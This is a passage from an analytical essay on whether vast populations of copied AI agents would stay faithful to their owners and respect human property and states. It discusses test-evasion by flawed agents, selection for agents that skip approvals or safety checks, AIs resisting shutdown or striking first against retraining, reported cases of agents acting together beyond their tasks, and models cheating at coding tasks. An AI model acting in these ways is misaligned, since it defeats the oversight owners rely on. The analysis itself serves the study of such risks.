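Each of the trillion agents has a trillion bits, so the expected number of wrong bits in the whole population is 0.000003. The chance that any agent has an error is therefore about three in a million. Two more copies of the instructions would make that chance far smaller still.

The calculation requires errors to be independent. A burst of radiation that damages all three copies at once would defeat the vote, as would a saboteur who edits all three. Storing copies in different places and comparing them with a published fingerprint of the original would help with both. Even so, slowly accumulating errors are not much reason to worry that agents will turn against their owners. Most errors would break the agent or do nothing anyway.

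Even an exact copy of an agent can change once it starts working. An agent that runs a mine for thirty years has to learn, and what it learns may alter its goals. Redundant storage protects the original file but provides no way to distinguish useful lessons from harmful ones. An owner could reset the agent to the original every month, but it would lose what it had learned about the mine.

### A flaw in the first agent

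Redundancy can't correct a flaw in the original agent. If that agent slightly prefers its own survival to its owner's orders, all three copies of its instructions contain that preference, so a vote among them won't detect it. More accurate copying passes the preference on more reliably to every descendant.

Copying also changes the kind of risk that owners face. Suppose any newly trained agent has a 10 percent chance of a serious hidden flaw. If somebody trained a trillion agents separately, and their flaws were unrelated, about 100 billion would be flawed, and owners could use the 900 billion sound ones to watch them. If somebody instead trained one agent and copied it a trillion times, there would be a 90 percent chance that all the agents were sound and a 10 percent chance that all were flawed. The expected number of flawed agents is the same in both cases, but with copying there might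 be no sound agents to warn the owners.

Developers could test the first agent thoroughly, and in one respect this should work better than testing people, because they can put a copy of the agent through a million simulated crises before releasing it. Rare flaws would still get through. Suppose a flaw affects one decision in a billion. A test of a million decisions would have only a 0.1 percent chance of revealing it, but a trillion agents each making 1,000 decisions a day would produce it about a million times a day.

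A million scattered mistakes a day might be tolerable in so large an economy, and developers could repair every agent at once after finding the cause. The outcome is much worse if one event, such as people trying to take back some authority, triggers the flaw in every agent. A test might not reveal that kind of flaw if the agent can tell a test from the real event.

Using several designs from different developers would lower the chance that all agents share a flaw. The designs would need to be truly different, because agents trained on the same data or on each other's output might share habits. Variety also has a drawback, because selection acts on differences between agents.

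### Selection among variants

Selection can make unfaithful agents common even if they are very rare at first. Suppose that for every million ordinary agents there is one variant that copies itself faster. If the variant makes a fraction s more doublings than the others, then after the others have doubled n times,

variants per million ordinary agents = 2^(sn)

The variants draw level when this reaches a million, which takes about 20/s doublings.

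| Extra doublings the variant makes | Doublings of the others before it draws level | Variants per million others after 13 doublings | Variants per million others after 40 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | About 2,000 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 5 percent | About 400 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 20 percent | About 100 | 6 | 256 |
| 50 percent | About 40 | 91 | About a million |

An economy of today's size would reach the Earth's energy limit after about thirteen doublings and use a noticeable part of the Sun's output after forty. A variant with a 5 percent advantage would therefore still be extremely rare when growth ended, while one with a 50 percent advantage could be as common as all the others combined. Even the faster variant would make up less than 1 percent of the population for about 27 of the 40 doublings, so owners who looked only at the typical agent would see little change for most of that time.

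Owners' own demands could produce an advantage as large as 50 percent. Agents at Anthropic now spend most of their session time waiting for people. A variant that skipped the wait could do several times as much work, and if more work led to more copies, its numbers might grow very quickly. A variant that only skipped one extra safety check would be closer to the 5 percent case.

Selection continues after the population stops growing, because hardware wears out, owners replace old software, and each replacement gives some agents another chance to leave more successors than others. Suppose the total number of agents stays fixed and a variant leaves 5 percent more successors than an ordinary agent each round. If it starts as one in a million, it becomes as common as ordinary agents after about 283 rounds. That takes around 2,800 years if owners replace their agents every ten years, but less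 than five and a half years if they replace them every week. Software agents could easily be replaced weekly, so a small advantage that hardly matters during a short burst of growth could determine the population's makeup soon afterwards.

The faster variant isn't necessarily the unfaithful one. As long as owners choose which agents to copy, agents that please their owners will spread, much as farmers have bred sheep that are easy to handle. Selection works against owners when they can't tell which agents are faithful, or when somebody else, perhaps the agents themselves, decides what gets copied.

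### Evolution against permanence

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects both. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes. Web browsers, for example, meet them. Chrome spread while Internet Explorer died out, and Microsoft built Internet Explorer's replacement on the same technology as Chrome.

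AI agents would also meet the conditions for natural selection. Armies, companies and private people would adapt agents to different purposes, so the agents would vary even without copying errors. Developers would base new versions on old ones or train them on similar data. Buyers would adopt some versions more than others. Hendrycks adds that AI generations could be very short, with code changing perhaps hundreds or thousands of times an hour, so AI systems might evolve as much in a year as animals do in thousands of years.

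Hendrycks illustrates the effect with two instructions. One company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent may obey the law nearly all the time, but it can break the law when that would give it an advantage, so on average it does better and competitors copy it. Hendrycks also expects buyers to favour both agents that are useful and agents that only seem useful, and a buyer who can't check the work will have trouble telling them apart. Agents that resist being switched off, or make themselves essential to a power grid, would also last longer.

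The second case is easier to doubt in an industry with good checks. A company whose agent breaks the law may face fines and lawsuits and lose customers. Hendrycks also uses "selfish" for any behaviour that spreads an agent at others' expense, whatever the agent intends. An AI that takes over a person's job often counts as selfish by this definition, even when it is doing what its owner ordered. Some of his argument therefore shows that AI systems will displace workers, not that they will stop serving their owners.

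The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a related danger in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), without assuming that any agent deceives anyone. In one of his scenarios, people have become software and can make themselves more productive by replacing parts of their minds with standard modules. Eventually the economy may consist of highly efficient modules in which nobody is conscious. In another scenario, minds that spend time on play, music or friendship lose out to minds that only work. Bostrom thought such pastimes may have survived in our ancestors because they helped with mating or alliances, and that their benefits might not always outweigh the time they take.

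If this happened, owners who kept control of their agents might still disappear, because selection would act on owners too. Bostrom concluded that under some conditions the only remedy would be for a singleton to change the rules of competition, for example with taxes and laws that favour the kinds of mind worth keeping. The singleton would have to start before the other kinds became too strong to tax.

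Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman take a very different view in "AGI and Lock-in" (2022). They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do about everything a human mind can, would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of values and pursue them for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. Computers can store the values, correct errors, and keep copies far enough apart that no local disaster destroys them all. An institution run by AI could also keep the same staff indefinitely, like the undying managers that Christiano imagined for private fortunes.

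They also consider agents that change as they learn. An institution could keep unaltered copies of its original minds, periodically run them to judge whether the current ones still pursue the same ends, and replace any that had drifted. This is better than wiping every agent's memory, but it works only if the originals understand what their successors are doing. After a thousand years, they might understand it no better than a human owner would.

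The two sides assume different amounts of competition, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. "AGI and Lock-in" is mainly about an institution strong enough to defend itself against everyone else, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could disturb it. Hendrycks describes many developers racing each other, and he accepts that unprecedented global coordination could prevent this competition and the selection it causes. If owners do compete, agents that serve none of them could fill the world by multiplying faster than the faithful ones, even if there are perfect records of what each owner originally wanted.

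Competition would do less damage if faithful agents could grow as fast as unfaithful ones, and Christiano's argument gives some reason to think they could. An agent that cares about its owner's long-term interests has the same reasons to build factories quickly as an agent that cares only about factories, and it can hand over the benefits later. Faithful agents would then be at a disadvantage only where being faithful slows them down, such as when they wait for approval, obey laws that others ignore, or keep people alive and comfortable in the meantime. This might take a few percent of an agent's time or most of it, depending largely on how often owners insist on being consulted. Owners could speed up their agents by asking to be consulted less often, but then they would depend even more on having got the first agent right.

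Permanent values wouldn't necessarily be good for the agents' owners. Error correction would preserve any flaw in the first agents along with everything else. An institution that lasted a million years would also serve whoever wrote its values, and most people might have no part in writing them.

### Two cases from 2026

Today's agents offer some evidence about faithfulness, but very little about what trillions of copies would do. METR reported in August 2026 that many of OpenAI's agents had acted together outside their assigned task. In September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved a new model because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within what people had permitted it to do.

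These cases show that present training methods don't guarantee faithful agents, even at a leading company with strong reasons to want them. METR's finding also weakens the hope that owners can always turn agents against each other. Agents with similar training may go wrong together, as one would expect if they share a flaw, although one case can't show how often this happens.

Neither case shows that the agents had a lasting desire for power, or that agents become less faithful as they copy themselves. Neither arose from long competition between variants, so the cases provide almost no evidence about selection. They also don't show how common such behaviour is, because people can report only what they notice.

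Far more capable systems could be either more faithful than today's or less. Some of today's failures may come from misunderstanding an instruction or its limits, and a more capable system would misunderstand less. It would also be better at recognising a test and behaving well until the test was over. If reports of such failures became rare, the change would therefore be hard to interpret, because the agents could be either faithful or very good at deception.

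OpenAI's decision is more encouraging, since people were still choosing which agents get copied and rejected one for being unreliable. They could accept the delay because an AI company that waits a month or two loses only some sales and perhaps its lead. The same delay would be much harder to accept if production doubled every day.

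## Whether agents would respect human property

An agent that doesn't serve its owner might still leave the owner's property alone, just as most shopkeepers pursue their own aims without stealing from their customers. In a 2009 essay, "Prefer Law to Values", Hanson argued that people should rely on this kind of restraint. He had asked his law and economics students what robots they would want, and most chose weak, short-lived ones that people could easily kill. Experts at a workshop around the same time mostly wanted robots with the right values. Hanson thought both groups had overlooked the most important thing, a law that both robots and people could accept.

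His case has four premises, some of which he left implicit, and a conclusion:

1. Agents need law among themselves.
2. The same law covers humans.
3. Taking humans out of its protection would cost the agents more than it gained them.
4. The law lasts.
5. So humans keep what they own, whatever else the agents want.

Hanson asks readers to imagine that they have to leave their country and choose another. Most would want a place where their skills earned a good living, useful things were cheap and theft was rare. Few would look for a place where everybody was short, stupid and sickly, or study surveys of what the inhabitants believed. A retiree would care less about the job market but just as much about theft. Hanson thinks humans will be in the retiree's position once robots are vastly more capable. They will have little to sell, but in such a rich world their savings should buy a comfortable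 place, though not a central one.

Suppose a Norwegian pensioner owns a flat in Spain. Her neighbours may not care about her, but the same land register lists her flat and theirs, so they would worry if a court let somebody take hers. She also has protections that humans in this scenario might lack. She can sell the flat and go home, the Norwegian government would complain on her behalf, and the Spaniards around her expect to grow old too, which gives them a reason to want pensioners protected.

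### Why agents might need law

Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* turns Hanson's idea into a proposal to give AIs with lasting aims the right to own property and earn wages, so that they have something to lose if property becomes insecure. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips could work, invest its earnings and buy paperclips, whereas a failed rebellion might leave it with none. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers.

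A single superintelligence that could defeat everyone else would have no such reason to hold back. *On owning galaxies*, an online essay about people who expect their AI shares to buy them galaxies, has the reader imagine being that AI and choosing whether to keep the universe or hand it to the less capable species that built it and do as they ask until they replace it. Assadi accepts that such an AI would have no selfish reason to respect property, but he thinks this scenario is unlikely. He gives a 5 to 10 percent chance that AI research speeds itself up explosively through better software alone. The data he cites would put the odds closer to even, so his lower figure depends on his judgement that a shortage of chips and fresh data would slow the process.

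A large number of agents could also do without property law if they could bind themselves to any agreement they liked, but Assadi doubts that they could. Even perfectly rational parties fail to reach agreements when they can't prove what they know or commit to future actions. Two groups of AIs might jointly build another AI to enforce a treaty, but either group could hide a back door in it. This is a reasonable argument that agents would need some law, but it supports a law that protects only agents as well as it supports one that also protects humans.

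### Whether the law would include humans

*On owning galaxies* supports Yudkowsky's fear that AIs would cut humans out of their legal systems. Countries keep treaties to avoid the damage of war, and AIs might respect each other's property for the same reason, but the arrangement would not include humans. The essay compares humans to the Aztecs, who had a lot of gold but weaker weapons than the Spanish.

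Assadi expects agents to respect human property for the same reason that other Americans respect Alaskans' property. Property in Alaska is worth about $1 trillion, excluding what the federal government owns. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war over it. Some Americans care about Alaskans, but Assadi thinks nobody tries this mainly because everyone else would wonder who was next, and many would stop working and investing.

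In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan (2026) objected that Alaskans are much like other Americans, while humans who produce nothing would be easy to tell apart from agents that produce something. An agent with a job could therefore feel safe while other agents robbed humans. Assadi replied that weaker AIs would not feel safe for long. Better AIs would eventually make them useless too, while they still owned their savings, and a rule that the useless lose their property would then apply to them. If the strongest agents robbed humans anyway, the weaker ones might refuse to work for the same wages.

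This reply assumes that old agents can't keep up with newer ones. Filan suggested that AIs might simply be easier to upgrade than people. More simply still, an agent that cares about some goal, and not about its own survival, can give everything it owns to a newer agent with the same goal and shut down. Such agents would need a law of gifts and inheritance, but they wouldn't have to worry about falling behind as they aged.

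Assadi's main historical evidence is War Communism, the policy of 1918 to 1921 under which the Bolsheviks took factories without compensation, requisitioned crops and banned private trade. By his figures, industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. A world war and a civil war caused part of these declines. The Bolsheviks also threatened nearly everybody's property, so the episode is weak evidence of what would follow a seizure aimed at one group.

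Henry VIII carried out a seizure of that kind. Between 1536 and 1540 he closed about 800 English religious houses, took their land and sold much of it. Most of the monks got pensions. Other landowners don't seem to have stopped relying on property rights for fear that their land would be taken next. Many of them bought the seized land, which gave them a reason to oppose its return.

The Cherokees lost their land even though they had treaties with the United States and had taken up the farming its government recommended. The Supreme Court sided with them against Georgia in 1832, but the federal government removed them a few years later. Assadi blames racism and a government too weak to keep settlers out, and he thinks the removal hurt Americans because other tribes stopped trusting their offers. He may be right, but the settlers kept the land and their own titles stayed secure.

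These cases suggest that a powerful group can take property from outsiders without ruining its own law if everyone can tell who the outsiders are. Assadi doubts that agents would draw the line between AIs and humans if many kinds of AI had worked alongside people for years. He thinks total seizure is more likely when a powerful society suddenly meets a much weaker one, as happened when British settlers reached Tasmania, killed many of its people and deported most of the survivors. He adds that denying AIs all rights would make the line between AIs and humans more prominent. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson similarly advises people to play down the difference between "them" and "us" and to use the same institutions for both.

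Assadi's everyday example of unequal parties at peace is that Amazon doesn't rob the man who sells ice cream on the beach. But the ice-cream seller can call a police force that Amazon doesn't run.

Agents might also respect human property because their developers trained them to. In a comment on the galaxies essay, Scott Alexander defended this as one possibility among several. Developers already train AI systems to follow a written specification, and he thinks later versions could continue to require them to serve users well and obey national law. He added that the executives and politicians who would have to approve any change are mostly rich and would have little time to replace the whole system. Other commenters replied that today's models cheat at programming tasks despite their specifications, and that newly powerful elites often use a change in technology to push out the old ones.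 Alexander agreed that nobody will keep any property if AI ends up with hostile aims.

### When seizure would pay

Assadi says that his argument works only if agents would lose more by giving up the present system than they would gain. A simple model can illustrate this, though its numbers are invented. Let humans hold a share s of all wealth. Suppose that agents who took it would lose a share c of all wealth, because they would trust the law less afterwards and so trade and invest less. Their net gain is

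s − c

and seizure pays only when s is larger than c. If c is 1 percent, agents who took half of all wealth from humans would come out ahead by 49 percent of the total. If humans held only a thousandth, the agents would lose nine times as much as they took.

Small holdings are therefore safer than large ones, but a share large enough to give humans influence over what happens to the solar system may also be worth stealing.

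In this model, humans become safer as their share of total wealth shrinks. If they begin with nearly everything and their wealth doubles half as often as the total, their share drops below 1 percent after the total has doubled fourteen times. The danger comes earlier, when humans still have a lot and agents have become strong enough to take it. But c would probably be higher in those years, while agents still depended on human suppliers and courts.

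The relevant share is all the property the agents would take at once. If they would take all human property together, owning only a single flat would not make someone safer.

The model also treats the agents as one body. A group that held 1 percent of all wealth might keep everything it stole and bear only about 1 percent of the damage to the law. With c at 1 percent, it would profit from stealing anything over 0.01 percent of all wealth, unless other agents stopped it. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law review article (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), mentions a similar case. The Portuguese Inquisition arrested merchants whom it suspected of secretly practising Judaism and took all their assets. Foreigners became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchant, because they could not recover a loan once the borrower was in prison. Trade suffered throughout the country, but the Inquisition used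 the money to look for more victims.

Resistance would add to c, since even a weak group can do some damage before it loses. Copying would add to the gain, because agents could run more copies of themselves on any computers they captured. Filan contrasted this with Americans who conquered Alaska, who could not fill it with copies of themselves. Assadi answered that computers are much easier to wreck than land, so the victims could threaten to destroy anything worth taking. Whether they could carry out the threat would depend on how well the stronger agents had guarded the machines, and Filan considered that an open question.

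### Claims to distant places

Agents might ignore the largest human property claims rather than seize them. *On owning galaxies* describes property rights as entries in government databases that people already often disregard. A person who owned a galaxy on paper would have no fence, factory or guard there. Agents could settle it without taking anything humans physically held, so other agents might see no threat to their own factories.

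In 1494 Spain and Portugal agreed to divide the newly found lands outside Europe between them, without consulting the people who lived there. France, England and the Netherlands later founded colonies on Spain's side anyway. They had far less success taking Mexico or Peru, where Spain had towns, mines and soldiers.

Distance would make such property titles even harder to defend. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that if an aggressor conquered a settled galaxy, nearby galaxies might not find out for millions of years. A court can't do much for an owner on that timescale. Zvi asks why anyone would respect unlimited private property, up to whole galaxies, when people can't count on it in the long run even on Earth.

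### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib, a legal scholar, and Goldstein, a philosopher, give agents a different reason to leave humans alone, which is that both sides can profit from dealing with each other. They start from present law, which treats an AI system as its developer's property. A company whose AI pursued unwanted aims would shut it down or retrain it, and the police would help if the AI resisted. An AI that foresaw this would have reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein describe the choice as a game with two players and invented payoffs:

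| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The AIs do better by attacking, whatever humans do. They get 1,000 instead of nothing if humans attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if humans don't. Humans are in the same position. So both attack and end up with 1,000, although each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AIs with punishment doesn't help, because they already expect humans to shut them down.

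Salib and Goldstein first consider a law against deleting AIs. Humans could still make AIs work for them, but would have to treat them well enough that the AIs got 1,500 and humans 3,500. AIs would then do better to obey than to fight, and humans would do better to use them than to leave them alone. But this solution is fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up at least 1,000 to keep the AIs from fighting. That would leave humans with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AIs alone. The AIs also might not believe that humans would keep obeying a law that required them to give up so much.

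Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue, as companies can. A contract not to conquer the world would be worthless, since no court could hold the winner to it. But a court can enforce a contract to supply computing power in exchange for a vaccine. If each such exchange gives each side a payoff of 3, then after 1,667 exchanges each side has 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking at the start.

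The total gain from trade depends on trade continuing. Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting, the lower weight that people give to later gains, and say that including it would generally just mean that more exchanges are needed for peace to be the better choice. That is true only while the discount is small. If every exchange has a chance q of being the last, the expected total is 3/q. With q at 0.05 percent, the total is 6,000, and peace yields more than attacking. At 0.1 percent, the total is only 3,000, so attacking yields more no matter how many exchanges the two sides plan.

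Each side also has to trust the other, because a side that keeps the peace gets nothing if the other attacks. If trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side can expect to do better by keeping the peace only if it thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to do the same. If trade is worth 14,000, a 10 percent chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein think granting rights would create some of this trust by showing what humans intend.

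They also cite real cases in which trade seems to have reduced violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other now see less conflict between them. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. In both cases, however, the two sides had roughly equal abilities and could remain useful to each other indefinitely.

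Salib and Goldstein mainly consider AIs of roughly human ability, with a wide margin either way. They accept that much more capable AIs might need nothing from people. They would also refuse AIs the right to copy or improve themselves freely, because either could upset the balance. A world with trillions of self-copying superintelligent agents would already be well past those limits.

### When human labour is worth almost nothing

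People and agents could still trade even if agents were better at everything. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour. She pays an accountant $300 to do it in an hour, because half an hour of her legal work is worth $500. Economists call this comparative advantage. Similarly, an AI short of chips might hire people to look after its machines so that it could spend all its computing power on something it valued more.

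This works only if people don't use up what agents are short of. Salib and Goldstein say that agents short of energy would do the work themselves, and would have a strong incentive to take over the world's power supply and let people starve. In a world of self-copying factories, chips might soon be plentiful, while energy and heat would still limit growth.

Suppose a machine can do a person's job on 50 watts. The person needs about 100 watts of food. If crops turn 1 percent of sunlight into food, growing it takes 10,000 watts of sunlight. Solar panels with 20 percent efficiency on the same land would power forty of the machines. The person could still find work, but competition with the machines would push their pay down to a fortieth of the cost of their food.

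The gains from trade with humans might never reach zero, but they could become too small to protect anyone. If human labour added only a millionth to the agents' income, the prospect of losing it would hardly deter them from seizing human property. Trade in land and other resources would help for a while, because buying them would often cost agents less than fighting for them, but that reason for peace would end once the agents had bought them all. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would not protect humans if human labour became worthless.

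If both sides could see that day coming, the danger would start earlier. Once fewer than 1,667 exchanges remain in the game, they are worth less in total than a successful attack. A side that expects the other to notice this has reason to attack even sooner. Assadi's argument holds up better here because it doesn't require humans to be useful. Even if humans lived entirely on rents and dividends, agents might still leave them alone for fear of weakening the law.

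### Losing property under a law that still holds

Agents could also take human property without breaking any law. A commenter on *Chalmers Reply #2* imagined 100 trillion AIs outvoting ten billion humans to remove the oxygen from the air, because it corrodes metal and feeds fires. Under such a law, people already alive could have their oxygen paid for, while anyone born later would have to buy it at market rates. The commenter also noted that rapid inflation could wipe out old savings.

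In another online debate, a sceptic worried that he could not afford a land tax based on what his flat would earn if it were filled with server racks. It had room for several hundred. A defender of property answered that the sceptic's shares would probably grow faster than the tax unless land became especially scarce. But land might well become scarce once the economy neared the limit on energy.

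Assadi's argument does not protect human property from general laws of this kind, because it relies on each agent fearing that it will be next. An agent that sees a human lose a flat to an ordinary land tax learns nothing about whether other agents would rob it. *On owning galaxies* suggests an even easier method, persuading people to sign their property away. The contract would be valid even though the human had been outwitted.

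Hanson hoped to protect people through retirement and bequest contracts. He wanted courts to enforce them so widely and consistently that later generations would be afraid to break them, because so much else would depend on contract law. Older generations could also use the contracts to pay younger ones to keep particular loyalties. This approach would protect better against open breaches than against a new tax, because a government can tax the income from a contract without breaking it.

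Hanson also gave a reason to doubt that any law would last many calendar years, which is that very fast minds could fit millennia of history into a few years. His ems would run about a thousand times as fast as people, so in five calendar years they would experience 5,000 years, roughly the time since people invented writing. If there were a 1 percent chance in each decade of experience that the law would stop protecting humans, the protection would have a 37 percent chance of surviving one calendar year and less than a 1 percent chance of surviving five. Agents that never die might change their laws much less often. But in many countries over the past few centuries, legal protections have failed more often than the assumed rate, and a human who retired at 65 would need the law to hold for perhaps 20,000 years of the agents' experience.

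### Giving AIs a stake

Patel wants to bring AIs into the existing legal system while humans still have something to bargain with. Humans own the chips, the factories and the capital, and the first highly capable AIs will still need human labour. AIs could in principle build a separate civilisation in the desert, but they would grow faster by leasing car factories and buying electricity from people. AIs that accepted human law would therefore outgrow those that left, as long as the law did not burden them too heavily.

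Patel thinks AIs would put up with moderate taxes for the benefit of humans, provided that humans kept their contracts and did not mistreat the AIs. He compares this with pensions. He estimates that about a fifth of an American's six-figure income goes to old people. Few people would choose to give strangers that much, but paying is easier than emigrating or becoming an outlaw. They might leave if the rate were 99 percent, or if the law forbade them to work.

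The sceptic in the debate about land taxes said that young people also tolerate pensions because they hope to retire, care about their parents, and would find it hard to organise against the old. He thought only the difficulty of organising might restrain AIs, and that very clever AIs would soon overcome it. The defender replied that any group of agents that organised against another would know that others could do the same to it, and noted that Americans leave the Amish alone. He added that secure property depends on agents being unsure who will be powerful later, and on their either disliking risk or gaining from investment and trade. If the strongest agents knew they would stay strongest, they would have less to fear from others.

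Giving AIs a stake would also be expensive. Filan asked why a company would build an AI that kept its own wages. Assadi suggested that companies could train AIs to hand over most of their pay willingly, or could own part of what each AI earned. Filan replied that a company able to make an AI that generous could train it to do whatever the company wanted, and would have little need for property law. Assadi largely agrees about the first AIs, but he expects values to drift as people and AIs make later generations, and he wants property law in place before training is no longer enough.

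The AIs would own whatever they earned and kept, so the human share of property would shrink, to almost nothing if Zvi is right about AIs that can own capital. The proposal would make AIs less likely to seize human property partly because humans would own less of it.

Some people would accept that bargain. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, has argued that a decline in human control need not be bad if it happens peacefully. There are good reasons to treat it differently from a violent takeover. Agents that became rich through work and trade could leave people alive, safe and far wealthier than before, and each human generation already gives way to a younger one whose values it didn't choose. But parents have years to influence their children, and most children care about their parents. Humans who owned a ten-thousandth of everything might live very well while the agents kept the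 law, but they could do almost nothing if the agents decided to change it.

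## Whether states would serve people they do not need

Secure property rights protect people who own property, but even in rich countries many people own very little. If wages disappeared, they would have to live on whatever the state gave them, as would most people in poorer countries. States now have practical reasons to look after these people, because they do the work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Machines that took over the work and the fighting would remove those reasons.

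### Drexler's argument that a state could discard people

Drexler argued in 1986 that a state with replicators and advanced AI could discard anyone, or in principle everyone, and still prosper. He contrasted states with dogs, which have evolved largely to please people because people decided which dogs would live and breed. States have survived because they were good at using people as leaders, police and soldiers. Most people in most states are workers, future workers or adults raising them, and most of the workers make, move or grow things. Replicators could do all of that work, and advanced AI could replace engineers, administrators and even leaders.

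Drexler thought the result would depend on whether the state existed to serve people or people existed to serve the state. Democracies roughly exist to serve people. If a democracy no longer needed its people, this would mainly mean it no longer needed them as bureaucrats and taxpayers, which they might welcome. Where people exist to serve the state, it has kept them alive because their labour was the basis of its power, and because killing them was expensive and hard to organise. Even so, totalitarian states killed millions of their own citizens in the twentieth century. Drexler feared that such states would kill far more once workers were unnecessary and killing was easy, so he thought it would be too dangerous to let an oppressive state develop these technologies first.

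It is hard to tell whether a state serves its people or uses them, because both kinds of state have had reason to do many of the same things. A state may build schools because parents want them or because it needs clerks and soldiers who can read. Prussia, an absolute monarchy, made schooling compulsory in 1763. A democracy might likewise treat its citizens well partly because it needs them, and nobody would find out how much that mattered until it no longer did.

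### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve people in large part because they need them. It gives two reasons why economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want. People steer these systems on purpose, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also can't run without people, so they have to keep people alive and reasonably willing to cooperate. The second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it. If AI replaced people, both influences would weaken, even if no AI system sought power or betrayed anyone.

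In the American economy, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output and wages about 60 percent, and most people can spend only because somebody pays for their work. Workers who lost their jobs to AI would lose both their income and the power to strike, and a harmful industry that people refused to work in could use AI instead. Firms would have strong reasons to switch, because they can copy a trained AI system at once and don't have to pay it a minimum wage or make social security contributions for it. Expecting automation would also speed it up. A student who thinks AI will do all accounting by the time she qualifies has little reason to study accounting, and with fewer accountants to hire, firms have more reason to buy AI.

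Culture has also depended on people, though less obviously, because ideas and customs have needed people to carry them. A belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. Many harmful beliefs survived, but this dependence limited how harmful they could be. AI systems that wrote, chose and spread most of what people read could remove this limit, because an ideology could then thrive while its human followers did badly. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes turned into a moody character that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text became training data for later models. Some models from other companies now slip into the same character after a few lines of prompting.

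States depend on people for taxes, labour, military service and everyday obedience to the law. Kulveit and colleagues think this has pushed rulers to provide schools and extend rights. They mention South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed about two generations later. AI would weaken this dependence by producing the taxable wealth, doing the work of police and soldiers, and making laws so complicated that nobody could use them without AI.

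The change in taxation could be very large. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government could raise by taxing wages:

maximum wage tax ÷ total income = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the capital share, and ε measures how far taxable work shrinks as the tax rises. With ε at 0.5 and a capital share of one third, the maximum is 50 percent of total income. If the capital share rose to 95 percent, the maximum would fall to about 5 percent. The government would then have to raise most of its money from machines and their owners, which would give it more reason to look after power stations than schools.

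As people lost influence in one area, they would lose it faster in the others. A company that replaced its workers could spend some of the extra profit on lobbying and advertising, win looser rules, and then replace more workers. Some remedies would help people in one area but weaken them in another. If the government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, it would make up for lost wages, but citizens who used to finance the government would depend on it instead. The government could threaten to withhold their income, and they would have no taxes to withhold in response. Similarly, a government that protected people from manipulative AI would gain more power over what they read.

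Kulveit and colleagues apply the distinction between relative and absolute loss to power as well as wealth. In the relative case, people would have much less say over what the economy produces or what the government does, however well they lived. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists can use modern tools to make more elaborate work and reach more people, but whose cultures are marginal in the countries where they live. In the absolute case, people would be unable to afford land, energy or food, or the state would treat them as a danger to be managed. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

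If a generous state keeps people comfortable but they have no influence over it, it could withdraw that support without any further change in who holds power.

### Would everyone lose, or only most people?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that Kulveit and colleagues have shown how most people could lose power, but not how everyone could. It accepts that states would have less reason to serve citizens whose labour was worth nothing, but says some humans would still own the AI companies and hold high office. If AI systems earned no wages, all the income would go to human owners. If they did earn wages, governments could take more than half in tax and give it to people.

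The people in charge would also have strong reasons to protect themselves. The critic thinks that a few dozen people control the leading governments and AI companies. Faithful AI advisers would warn them before a policy cost them their power, and they would be few enough to agree on a different one. The critic can't see how the process would remove the American and Chinese presidents or the heads of the AI companies. The critic guesses that all humans losing power despite faithful AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by unfaithful AI.

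This is a good reason to doubt that humanity as a whole would lose control to faithful AI. But people who own nothing would be just as powerless under forty human rulers as they would be if no humans ruled.

In the discussion that follows *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit doubts that a few dozen people really control a state. He thinks the person nominally in charge often serves the institution. Britain's tax office descends from thirteenth-century customs collectors and still works in the king's name, but the king no longer decides what it collects or how the money is spent. A government's AI could serve the government as an institution, in which case officials might end up approving whatever it proposed. Or it could serve one person, such as the president, which would turn a republic into a dictatorship. Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to fight an AI that served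 one person. The critic asks why officials who were approving whatever an AI proposed would not notice and change its goals.

Another commenter pointed out that English kings did not give up their power peacefully. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, and later kings gave way knowing this. This history supports the critic, because it suggests that rulers give up power mainly when somebody can force them to, and a ruler with a loyal automated army would have much less to fear.

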